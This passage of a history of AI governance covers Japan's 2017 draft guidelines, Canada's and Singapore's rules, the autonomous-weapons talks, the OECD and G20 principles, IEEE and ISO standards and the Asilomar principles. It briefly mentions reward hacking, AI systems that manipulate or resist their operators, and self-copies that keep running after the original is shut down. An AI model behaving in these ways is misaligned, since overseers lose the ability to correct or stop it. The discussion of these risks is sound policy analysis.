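Japan raised the subject internationally more than a year before China's plan. It was due to host the G7's information and communication ministers in Takamatsu in April 2016. Two weeks before the meeting, The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) reported that the Japanese government wanted international rules with which AI developers "will have to comply". It also reported growing demand for ways to stop AI programs from running out of control and harming people.

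Sanae Takaichi, Japan's minister for internal affairs and later prime minister, brought a short handout from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications titled *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. It proposed eight principles: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Researchers were to take these into account, a much weaker requirement than compliance. Either the newspaper had overstated the plan or the ministry had softened it within two weeks.

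At the closing press conference, Takaichi said that people expected AI to match human intelligence "some day" and that the G7 should develop principles with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the transcript, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *G7 ICT Ministers’ Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa, Joint Press Conference* (2016), the British, American and German representatives spoke about internet access, data and industry but did not mention AI, which suggests that they had other priorities. The ministers adopted a charter, a declaration and an annex. They did not adopt Takaichi's eight AI principles, but they agreed to keep discussing such principles.

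### What the Japanese draft meant by control

In October 2016 the ministry set up an expert body, the Conference toward AI Network Society. Its members were mostly academics, along with executives from companies such as Fujitsu, Hitachi, IBM, Microsoft and Google. The conference published its *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* on 28 July 2017, eight days after China released its plan. The guidelines kept Takaichi's eight principles and added a ninth, on making AI systems work together.

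For controllability, the experts recommended work at two stages.

1. Before release, developers should check that a system meets its formal requirements and also does what they actually intended. One way is to experiment in a laboratory or a sandbox, a closed environment from which the system cannot affect anything outside.
2. Once the system is running, people "or other trustworthy AI systems" should supervise it. Developers should consider whether the available countermeasures, such as shutting the system down, disconnecting it or repairing it, would be effective.

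A footnote to the first recommendation gives reward hacking as an example of what to look for and cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published a year earlier. The second recommendation demands more than fitting an off switch, because the switch has to work. Another AI system might supervise faster than a person could, but somebody would still have to establish that the supervising system is trustworthy.

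The narrower safety principle concerns harm to life, body or property, mainly through actuators (the motors and other parts that let a machine move things). Developers can reduce the danger at its source, for example by limiting how forcefully a robot arm moves, or add a protective device such as automatic braking. If a machine might have to choose whom to protect in an accident, its developers should explain why they designed it as they did.

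The experts wrote their definition of AI mainly for the narrow systems already in use, but noted that it could also cover general AI if the system changed its own outputs or program by learning or other means. The guidelines apply only to systems connected to a network, so they do not cover a system's development before it is connected. The experts left out development in closed laboratories partly out of respect for academic freedom.

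They gave several reasons for keeping the guidelines non-binding. They thought regulation was inappropriate while AI was still developing, and they did not want to hold back particular techniques or place excessive burdens on developers. They also expected AI services to cross borders, and hoped that many countries would share the guidelines and revise them as the technology changed. Because the guidelines imposed no obligations, they could also apply to a very broad group of developers.

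These are good reasons not to write detailed technical rules in 2017, but weaker reasons to avoid every obligation. For instance, a duty to be able to disconnect a dangerous system would apply whichever technique its developer had used.

Japan's draft contributed to the OECD's work and, through it, to the principles that the G20 adopted in Japan in 2019. Japan kept to the same approach in its 2025 AI law, which lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies but contains no penalties.

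### A visa application in Canada

Canadian officials began drafting their directive in October 2017, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees the federal administration, issued the directive, which launched on 4 March 2019. Compliance became mandatory in April 2020.

The Canadian directive covers software that makes or recommends an administrative decision about a person. This is broader than Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which applies only to fully automated decisions. The directive does not apply to companies' own decisions, national security systems or systems still in testing.

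Before using such software, a department must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a percentage score that places the system in one of four levels, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The levels range from Level I, for decisions with little or no impact, usually brief and reversible, to Level IV, for decisions with very high and often irreversible impacts. The table gives the main duties in an early version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021).

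| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | One expert review, or a journal article | Two expert reviews, or a journal article | As level III |
| Notice to the public | None | A plain notice wherever people apply | Also a description of how the system works | As level III |
| Explanation | General, for common results | With every refusal | With every refusal | With every refusal |
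| Final decision by a human | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Repeated courses, with proof of completion |
| Backup plan | None | None | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top official | The Treasury Board |

For example, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses software to process visitor visa applications from abroad. If an application is routine, the software can find the applicant eligible, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*. An officer then checks whether the person is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. The remaining applications go to an officer for a full review. Only an officer can refuse an application, the government told Parliament in an answer on openparliament.ca.

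IRCC placed this system at level II, which required one expert review, a public notice, explanations for refusals and documentation for its staff. At level III it would also have needed a second review or a journal article, training courses, a backup plan and approval from IRCC's top official. The directive lets software at level II decide alone, so it does not require an officer's involvement, which is the most important protection for applicants.

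The rating is reasonable because the software cannot refuse anyone. But people whose applications it does not approve may wait longer, so biased rules could still disadvantage some groups. The expert review is less reassuring because the National Research Council, a federal research body, carried it out in 2018, before the directive existed. IRCC acknowledges in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* that the review does not cover everything in the directive.

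If a department breaks the rules, the Treasury Board can take any measure allowed by Canada's law on public finances against the institution or individual employees. IRCC reported in *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a question from a member of Parliament, that nobody had found it or its staff in breach. It had published seven assessments, more than any other department, and all were rated level II. This is only moderate evidence that the directive works, because departments fill in their own questionnaires, though anyone can read and dispute the results.

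The government has since tightened the directive. The April 2023 version requires departments to test the model as well as its data for bias, and to publish the expert review or a summary of it before using the system. A separate bill to regulate companies lapsed in January 2025. The directive has never specifically addressed advanced AI. AIGS Canada, an AI safety group, called this a critical gap in *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and asked for compulsory safety cases, with safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation.

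### Singapore's voluntary version

Singapore also linked human involvement to risk, but left the decision to companies. It released its Model AI Governance Framework at Davos on 23 January 2019. *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework* (2019), the announcement from its media and communications regulator, IMDA, presented the framework as practical guidance for the private sector. Companies could try it out and send comments until 30 June.

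Singapore's framework is based on two principles: AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should put people first. A company estimates how likely a wrong decision is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. It then chooses whether a person makes each decision with advice from the system, the system acts while a person watches and steps in if necessary, or the system acts alone. For example, a shop might let software recommend shoes without supervision, while a hospital would want a doctor to confirm a diagnosis.

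This is close to the reasoning behind Canada's levels. But a Canadian department whose system reaches level III must have a human make the final decision and must publish its assessment, while a company in Singapore can choose any arrangement and doesn't have to publish anything. When the second edition of Singapore's framework appeared, Data Protection Report's *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) noted that it "is not legally binding". Singapore's data protection law carries fines, but only for misusing personal data. The country's 2024 framework for generative AI is also voluntary.

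### Who had to do what

| Text | Long-term safety | Who is bound | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's plan, 2017 | A mention of "robot alienation" | Ministries and local governments, as an instruction | No set penalty |
| Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | Research on general AI and superintelligence | Nobody | Nothing |
| Chinese national principles, June 2019 | Research on "more advanced" AI | Nobody | Nothing |
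| Japan's draft guidelines, 2017 | A footnote on general AI; advice on shutdown and reward hacking | Nobody | Nothing |
| Canada's directive, 2019 | None | Federal departments | Measures against the department or its staff |
| Singapore's framework, 2019 | None | Nobody | Nothing |

The Beijing text has the clearest statement on superintelligence but isn't legally binding, unlike the Canadian directive, which doesn't mention the subject. This is partly for a practical reason, since the Treasury Board can check whether a department has published an assessment, but nobody could check whether China had done enough "strategic designs".

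### China's unfinished law

China partly met its goal of having its first AI laws by 2025. It introduced binding regulations on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on synthetic media and generative AI in 2023. Companies that offer influential generative AI services to the public must carry out an *anquan* (safety or security) assessment. Politically forbidden content is prominent in the technical standard for these assessments, though few engineers outside China would consider it an AI safety issue.

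The State Council also put a general AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023, but China still had none by November 2026, according to the Caixin news report *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" law and create safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, but gave no date.

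*如何应对人工智能就业替代风险* (周, 2026), a report on the same press conference, gives more of Wang's plans. The government would review its rules periodically because the technology changes quickly, and would support regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under supervision. It would also encourage developers to disclose safety risks and report incidents and vulnerabilities, though Wang did not specify whether reporting incidents would be mandatory. The harms he discussed included job losses, deepfakes and emotional dependence on AI, but not loss of control.

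## What did international organisations agree on?

By the end of 2019, governments had agreed on eleven guiding principles for autonomous weapons and five principles for AI in general, none of them legally binding. Autonomous weapons were the only danger from AI with a standing treaty forum, where the same states met every year and could in theory write binding rules. Those states began discussing the weapons in 2014 but did not agree to start drawing up an international instrument until November 2026.

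### Room for another protocol

Governments discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or harm civilians indiscriminately. Its restrictions are in five protocols, and its members can add more. In 1995 they added one banning lasers designed to blind people, before any army had widely used them. Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite this ban as proof that governments can forbid a weapon in advance.

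States could have taken the subject to the UN General Assembly instead. Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* explains that the CCW is attractive partly because it decides by consensus, rather than by majority as the Assembly does, so a single state can block anything it dislikes.

France, which was chairing the convention, called a four-day informal meeting of experts for May 2014. Two more followed, in 2015 and 2016. The third drew 94 countries, an unusually high number for an informal meeting, according to Stop Killer Robots (2016). In December 2016 the members replaced these meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts. *Talks to Explore ‘Killer Robots’ Ban* (Abramson, 2017) reported that Russia thought this was too early but did not block it. The group first met in November 2017, with a mandate to "explore and agree on possible recommendations" but not to negotiate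 a treaty.

### The letter of July 2015

AI researchers had meanwhile asked for a ban. On 28 July 2015, at a major AI conference in Buenos Aires, the Future of Life Institute released an open letter against "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed it, including Stuart Russell, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The institute's letter of January 2015 had asked only for research. This one asked governments to prohibit something, and its argument ran as follows:

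1. Weapons that choose their own targets could be practical within years, not decades.
2. If any major military power develops them, others will follow, and an arms race is almost inevitable.
3. They need no rare materials, unlike nuclear weapons, so they will become cheap and common, the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
4. They will then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords, for whom they would be well suited to assassination or to killing members of one ethnic group.

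Defenders of autonomous weapons usually reply that a machine may aim more accurately than a frightened soldier. This doesn't answer the letter, because greater accuracy would also make a cheap weapon more useful to an assassin. Verification is a more serious difficulty, because a drone that waits for a person to approve each strike may differ only in its software from one that doesn't, and an inspector would struggle to tell them apart.

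In August 2017 the heads of AI and robotics companies, including Elon Musk, wrote to the CCW. According to Lawfare, they warned that autonomous weapons threatened to become the "third revolution in warfare". They begged the members to find a way to protect people from these weapons, but did not explicitly ask for a ban.

### Who wanted what

*UN panel agrees to move ahead with debate on 'killer robots'* (2017) reports that campaigners counted 22 countries that supported a ban in November 2017. Their list had grown to about 30 by the end of 2019. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, describes the other proposals made by then. Some states supported more than one proposal.

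| Proposal in 2019 | Supporters |
|---|---|
| A binding treaty or protocol that prohibits or regulates the weapons | Many states, including Austria, Brazil and Chile |
| A ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them | China |
| A political declaration, perhaps leading to a code of conduct | France and Germany |
| Better national legal reviews of new weapons, with more sharing of information | Argentina and others |
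| A document explaining how existing law applies | Portugal |
| No new legal measures | Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States |

The last group argued that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covered every weapon. Russia and the United States added that autonomy could improve compliance with the law by making force more precise. Brazil feared that autonomy would weaken accountability because there might be nobody to hold responsible for a machine's choices. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, also objected on moral grounds, citing the clause in the law of war on "the dictates of the public conscience".

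Both sides saw some value in legal reviews, in which a government checks whether a new weapon would be lawful before adopting it. But Austria pointed out that each state conducts reviews at its own discretion, so they set no common standard. A panel of scientists added that a weapon's machine-learning components may be hard to review. British MPs had heard about the same difficulty in 2016.

The experts also could not agree on a definition of autonomous weapons. Most accepted that the subject was autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, and that this autonomy was a matter of degree. India wanted to concentrate on weapons that could learn or redefine their own mission, but Costa Rica and Peru thought this too narrow. At a session in August 2019, the Russian delegation insisted that autonomy was not a key characteristic of autonomous weapons, because many existing weapons already had it.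 Many states preferred to set definitions aside and discuss how much human involvement to require.

States disagreed about wording even on that question. Most spoke of "human control", but the United States preferred "human judgement" and insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the group's 2019 report, over the objections of Brazil and Costa Rica. The report instead referred to "human–machine interaction", which is broad enough to include almost anything a person does with a weapon.

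### Eleven principles

In 2018 the experts had listed ten "possible guiding principles". In 2019 they dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, on human–machine interaction. The convention's members endorsed the list that November. In substance, they agreed that:

- humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and states must check the legality of any new weapon;
- people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, within a chain of command, because accountability cannot pass to a machine;
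- interaction between people and machines should ensure that the weapons comply with the law;
- risk assessment should be part of design, testing and deployment, and states should consider hacking, theft by terrorists and the spread of the weapons;
- policy should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology or treat machines as if they were people;
- the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject.

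Richard Moyes assessed the principles one by one in *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), published by Article 36, a British non-profit named after the treaty article on legal reviews of weapons. He found that most of them added little. One affirmed that humanitarian law applied to autonomous weapons, which no state had ever disputed. He thought the eleventh was useful, but only as a placeholder, because it did not explain what kind of human-machine interaction was enough. He also found it implausible that regulation would hinder peaceful technology, since the ban on blinding lasers had not affected civilian lasers.

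He was more hopeful about the principle on risk assessment. It was loosely worded and applied to all weapons, so it might lead states to examine sources of unpredictability that a legal review would miss. This principle was probably the most useful part of the text for AI safety, but the members attached no standard or inspection to it.

Moyes was right that the principles settled little. They did record a point of agreement, which Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin describe as a consensus that autonomy in weapons cannot be unlimited. But they specified no limit, so a military could adopt almost any weapon and plausibly claim to have followed them.

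States at the same November meeting could not agree to begin work on a legal instrument, Arms Control Today reported. Almost every state wanted the experts to meet for 30 days over the next two years, but Russia alone wanted 20, citing the convention's poor finances. The members settled on 10 days in 2020 and between 10 and 20 days in 2021.

### The Pentagon's own rule

The United States already had a national rule that went further than the principles. On 21 November 2012 the Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, which binds its staff. Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The department must test the weapons under realistic conditions. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time its commander intended, it must break off or ask a human operator before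 continuing.

Senior officials must also approve most lethal weapons that would select and attack targets on their own, once before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. Some defensive systems that operate under human supervision, such as those that protect ships and bases from missiles, are exempt.

The directive lets officials approve a fully autonomous weapon and decide what level of judgement is "appropriate". It is therefore neither a ban nor a requirement that a person approve every strike, though people often describe it as one or the other. Still, it sets out a procedure in which named officials can refuse approval, and the eleven principles contain nothing comparable. The weakness of such a rule is that the department can waive or rewrite it without asking any other country. The department revised the directive in January 2023 and kept the central phrase.

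### The decision of November 2026

The expert group was supposed to produce recommendations for 2021. It discussed a treaty, a declaration and doing nothing, but could not reach consensus on any conclusions, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Supporters of a treaty then turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2023 it voted 152 to 4 for a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which only required the UN Secretary-General to collect countries' views and write a report.

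By the CCW's review conference in November 2026, 98 states wanted a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 21 November, the convention's 128 parties agreed to launch the "elaboration" of an international instrument over the next two years. The conference president, Julien Thoni, told AFP that some governments had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Thoni expected the work to distinguish weapons that humanitarian law forbids from those that states may use under regulation.

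Campaigners called the outcome watered down, and it does leave open whether the instrument will be binding. But it is more than the members could agree on in 2019, when they would not commit to any instrument. The United States and Russia are still reluctant to accept binding rules, and either can block the result.

### Why weapons had a forum

Diplomats could discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva because a treaty on other weapons already existed, with annual meetings and a procedure for adding rules. Armies are the main buyers of autonomous weapons, so the governments in the discussions would be the ones that had to comply with any new rules. The danger also centred on one act, choosing and attacking a target, though lawyers disagreed about where that act began. From 2013 an organised campaign also worked on the issue, and its members included veterans of the successful efforts to ban landmines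 and cluster bombs.

General AI met none of these conditions. No treaty covered software in a laboratory, most leading developers were companies, and no such system existed for diplomats to examine. Driverless cars and lending software did exist, but national regulators could deal with them, so a treaty seemed less urgent.

The consensus rule probably helped to create the weapons forum, because military powers could join the talks knowing that nobody could outvote them. The same rule then let them block a treaty.

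### The OECD's fourth principle

The most widely accepted international text on non-military AI was the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD had worked on AI policy since 2016, the year Japan proposed its own principles to the G7. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group to help write a standard. More than 50 people from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and campaign groups met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris and once each at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and in Dubai. The committee approved a draft in March 2019, and ministers adopted it on 22 May.

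The OECD (2019) announced that 42 countries had signed up to its AI principles: its 36 members and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. In *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (2019), Alexander, an official at the US Commerce Department, welcomed the principles as the first significant step of their kind. The Trump administration probably found them easy to accept because they required no new regulation.

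The first three principles concern inclusive growth, human-centred values and transparency. The fourth, Principle 1.4, concerns "robustness, security and safety" and had three parts in 2019. The fifth concerns accountability.

- AI systems should work properly throughout their lives and pose no "unreasonable safety risk". This covers normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions.
- The people and organisations that run AI should ensure traceability, so that others can analyse a system's results by going back to its data, processes and decisions.
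- They should manage risks continuously, at each phase from design to operation, as far as their role and ability allow.

Suppose a hospital buys software that sorts X-rays by urgency. Under the first part, the software should still be reasonably safe if a scanner is badly adjusted, or if staff use it on children when its makers tested it on adults, because both are easy to foresee. Under the second part, investigators should be able to find out why it ranked an X-ray of a broken neck as least urgent. Under the third part, the maker and the hospital should keep looking for such errors after installation.

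The OECD's advice is sensible and covers both the maker and the user of a system. But the original text did not define "unreasonable" or mention switching a system off, which Japan's experts had already discussed in 2017. In May 2024, the OECD added a recommendation for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. It also moved traceability and risk management to the principle on accountability.

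The OECD's change to its definition of an AI system is just as relevant to long-term safety. In 2019 it defined an AI system as a machine-based system that works towards "human-defined objectives". This assumes that a machine pursues the goals people gave it, which researchers on value alignment doubt. In November 2023 the OECD replaced the phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives" and recognised that some systems keep changing after deployment.

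### What adherence requires

A government that accepts the recommendation becomes an "Adherent". Unlike OECD Decisions, Recommendations are not legally binding on members. When the AI principles came out, the OECD described its Recommendations as having "great moral force" and expected adherents to do their "utmost" to carry them out. It now describes them as a political commitment and expects adherents to do their "best".

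Adherents should promote the five principles and follow five recommendations in their own policies: invest in research, support the data and computing that AI depends on, adapt regulation, prepare workers and cooperate internationally. They do not have to pass laws, set up an inspectorate or punish companies. The OECD's own committee had to review progress and report on it within five years. Companies are among the "AI actors" that the principles address, but they are not adherents.

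The OECD argued in 2019 that such texts can still be influential, citing its privacy guidelines, on which many national privacy laws are based. The precedent is fair, but the guidelines date from 1980 and took decades to have that effect. The committee's 2024 review found that the AI principles were a significant and useful reference for national policy. This self-assessment is weak evidence. The EU's AI Act is better evidence, because its definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's revised one. By May 2024, the number of adherents had risen to 47, including the EU (OECD, 2024).

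### What the G20 left out

The G20 brings together the largest economies, including several that had not signed up to the OECD's text: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Under Japan's presidency in 2019, the group's trade and digital ministers attached "G20 AI Principles" to their statement in Tsukuba on 9 June, less than three weeks after the OECD adopted its text. The G20 leaders welcomed the "non-binding" principles at Osaka later that month.

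The five principles in the annex published by the G20 (2019), including 1.4, are almost word for word the same as the OECD's. The differences are in the text around them.

| | OECD, May 2019 | G20, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Five principles | Adherents should "promote and implement" them | The G20 "supports" them |
| Five recommendations to governments | Adherents should implement them | The G20 "takes note" of them |
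| Definitions | Five terms, including "AI system" and "AI actors" | None |
| Joining | Open to other countries | No procedure |
| Follow-up | A report within five years | None |

In diplomatic language, "taking note" of something means acknowledging it without endorsing it. The G20 also kept the duties of "AI actors" but dropped the explanation of who they are. In return for the weaker text, the OECD's principles gained the support of China and Russia, which no other general statement on AI safety had by then. In their Osaka declaration, G20 leaders presented the principles as a way to build public trust in AI and realise its full potential.

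### From superintelligence to policing

Long-term AI safety reached the United Nations before 2020 through the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), which advises governments on crime and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. On 7 October 2015, UNICRI helped Georgia's diplomatic mission hold an event at UN headquarters in New York (UNICRI, *CBRN National Action Plans*, 2015). Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom were the academic speakers (UNICRI slides, 2016). That November, UNICRI briefed delegates to the Chemical Weapons Convention in The Hague, touching on existential risk from general AI or superintelligence.

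These were side events, where diplomats could listen but had nothing to vote on. They did lead to an institution, the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, which UNICRI announced in September 2016. On 7 September 2017, UNICRI signed an agreement with the Netherlands to host the centre. Its tasks were to monitor developments, train people, build an international network and contribute to policy (UNICRI, 2017), but it had no power to regulate.

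The centre soon concentrated on law enforcement and national security, including how criminals might misuse AI. Its best-known product is a toolkit to help police forces use AI responsibly, published with Interpol in 2023. This near-term work is useful and suits a crime institute, but the centre's focus left no UN body responsible for following up on what Bostrom and Tegmark had come to New York to discuss.

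### A climate panel for AI

In December 2018, Canada and France announced a more ambitious plan, an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The climate panel's scientists assess published evidence rather than conduct new research for it. Governments approve the summaries line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown later. A similar panel could have given officials a shared account of what AI could do and how soon. They badly lacked one when the White House and the House of Lords were each relying on a handful of experts.

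The United States resisted, partly from concern that the panel would slow innovation, and was the last G7 country to join. The project had become the Global Partnership on AI by the time it started on 15 June 2020. Its founding members were the EU and 14 countries, not including China. The partnership's experts worked in groups on responsible AI, data, the future of work, and innovation. They produced projects and reports on particular subjects, but no regular assessment for governments to approve. In July 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's work on AI.

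Others later revived the original idea. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, came out of the 2023 Bletchley summit and reviews the evidence on the risks of advanced AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. A panel with a similar purpose could have been working by 2020 if the first proposal had gone ahead unchanged.

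### UNESCO and the Council of Europe

Two more organisations started work in the last months of 2019. In November, the members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, asked the agency to draft a recommendation on the ethics of AI. All 193 members adopted it two years later. It is not binding, but it is firmer in places than the OECD's text. It states that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, that people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems, and that AI systems should not have legal personality, which had been a controversial idea in the European Parliament. UNESCO's members at the time included China but not the United States.

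In September 2019 the ministers of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, set up a committee to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. After negotiations, the Council adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. It is the first international treaty on AI that is legally binding on the countries that ratify it. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it on the day it opened for signature that September.

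Countries that ratify the convention must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must identify and reduce risks, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The convention fully covers public authorities, but each country can choose how to deal with risks from private companies. National defence is outside its scope, countries may exempt national security, and most research and development is exempt until a system is in use. The convention therefore does little about autonomous weapons or machines beyond human control, the two dangers that had brought AI to diplomats' attention in 2014 and 2015.

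## What did engineering bodies and AI companies promise?

Engineering bodies offered guidance and technical standards, while AI companies promised to limit their own conduct. Some of these texts went further on general AI than any government agreement, because engineers and companies could write about systems that were still in the laboratory. These texts were also harder to enforce. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI weapons in February 2025. OpenAI's non-profit kept control of the company that year, partly because two state attorneys general had the power to object.

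### Three versions of one handbook

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is the world's largest technical professional organisation, with over 400,000 members. In April 2016 it launched a Global Initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, hoping to get beyond what it called "paranoia" and "uncritical admiration". Volunteers then wrote a handbook called *Ethically Aligned Design*, which went through three versions.

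| Version | Size | General AI and superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016, draft for comment | Eight sections by over 100 experts | A full chapter |
| December 2017, second draft | Five more sections; over 250 experts | An updated chapter |
| 2019, First Edition | Eleven chapters and eight general principles | No chapter |

The chapter on general AI first appeared in IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute led the committee responsible for it, so the circle of institutes that had briefed governments was at work here too. The committee gave research teams four main pieces of advice:

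- Cultivate a "safety mindset". Security engineers look for ways to break a system before an attacker does. AI teams should look for unintended behaviour in the same spirit, and put much more work into it as their systems become more capable.
- Keep systems "corrigible". Operators should be able to shut a system down or modify it, and the system should help them do so, or at least not resist.
- Make systems "safe by design". If everything goes according to plan, the precautions around a system should turn out to be unnecessary.
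- Set up review boards of impartial experts, who would follow a project from its start.

A system is not safe by design if it has strong reasons to manipulate its operators and only their restrictions on its actions prevent it from doing so. The committee wanted teams to treat such restrictions, along with tripwires and monitoring, as a backup.

The committee also thought that safety would be hard to add later, and gave the programming language C as a warning. To save memory, C's designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length at the start. This left programs open to buffer overflows, in which text runs past the space meant for it, and attackers were still exploiting them more than forty years later. Another example was the brain, which evolution produced by trial and error. Re-engineering a brain so that people could trust it with unchecked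 power would be very hard.

The committee expected real AI systems to combine human design with this kind of search. Developers now build the strongest models largely through search, using gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers little by little to reduce errors. Companies now rely heavily on the monitoring and restrictions that the committee wanted only as a backup.

The committee's advice on review boards was more practical. Boards should decide in advance which events would trigger a special review, such as a system greatly outperforming expectations, improving itself rapidly or resisting correction. This improved on the White House plan to watch for milestones because it tied each event to a response. The committee also wanted researchers to be able to warn the wider AI community, without fear of retribution, if their laboratory was falling behind on safety.

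None of this is in the First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019. The editors explained in the acknowledgements that they had left out three chapters "for timing reasons", and that these might appear later if IEEE accepted them. The other two omitted chapters were on autonomous weapons and on extended reality (virtual reality and similar technologies). Extended reality was hardly controversial, which makes timing a more believable explanation than a wish to avoid controversy. The finished edition covered human rights, well-being, transparency and misuse. Its summary called for rules to ensure "effective human control" over certain decisions, but the edition had no chapter on systems that might resist that control.

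### From guideline to numbered standard

IEEE offered the handbook as guidance, and stated that the views in it were not necessarily its own. Nobody could breach it. A numbered IEEE standard goes through a more formal process:

1. The standards board of IEEE authorises a project.
2. A working group drafts requirements precise enough for someone to test.
3. A wider group votes on the draft.
4. The board approves the result and IEEE publishes it. A standard that nobody revises within ten years becomes inactive.

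By the end of 2017 the Global Initiative had inspired eleven such projects, most of them on privacy, bias, transparency and well-being. P7009, on fail-safe design, came closest to addressing the worry about control. It was meant to let people measure, test and certify a system's ability to fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong. A hospital could write such a requirement into a contract for a delivery robot and have an engineer check it, which it could not do with a "safety mindset".

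According to IEEE (2024), the fail-safe standard took about seven years, from the board's authorisation of the project in June 2017 to publication in July 2024. A fail-safe works best when designers know what a safe state is. A delivery robot, for example, can simply stop. Everitt and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a general AI has started copies of itself on other machines to help with its task. Its operators might shut down the original while the copies, which "may not get the message", keep running.

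Two other bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), founded a joint committee on AI in 2017, known as SC 42. It first met in April 2018. The history published by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), its parent committee, shows that most of its safety work began after the period had ended:

- In April 2020 it approved a project on functional safety, meaning the parts of a machine that prevent accidents. This covers AI inside a safety device, ordinary safety devices that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps to design such devices.
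- In October 2020 it approved ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage AI. The standard appeared in December 2023.
- In April 2021 it agreed to put a project on the controllability of AI systems to a vote.

An auditor can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers the company's procedures and doesn't show that any particular model is safe. ISO now credits the committee with 59 standards.

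SC 42's standards are voluntary, but under the EU's AI Act, a developer that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. SC 42 cooperates with the European committee drafting those standards, which gives its work the clearest route to legal force of anything engineers wrote before 2020.

### Ninety per cent agreement at Asilomar

Asilomar is a conference centre on the Californian coast where biologists met in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference there on beneficial AI. IIIM (2017), an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, counted 150 participants, including Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet. Participants came from varied fields, and *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*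 (2017), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes its writer's ride from the airport with two computer scientists, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and a UN chemical weapons inspector.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the conference organisers arrived at their principles. Before the conference, they collected opinions from existing reports on AI, condensed them into a list of principles, surveyed the participants and revised the list. At the conference, small groups proposed changes, new principles and sometimes several competing versions of the same principle. All the participants then rated every version, and the organisers kept only those that at least 90 per cent supported, which left 23 principles.

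The last five, under the heading "Longer-term Issues" in Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), are about long-term safety:

- Capability caution (19): people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since there is no consensus.
- Importance (20): advanced AI could profoundly change life on Earth, and deserves care and resources to match.
- Risks (21): planning for catastrophic or existential risks should be in proportion to their expected impact.
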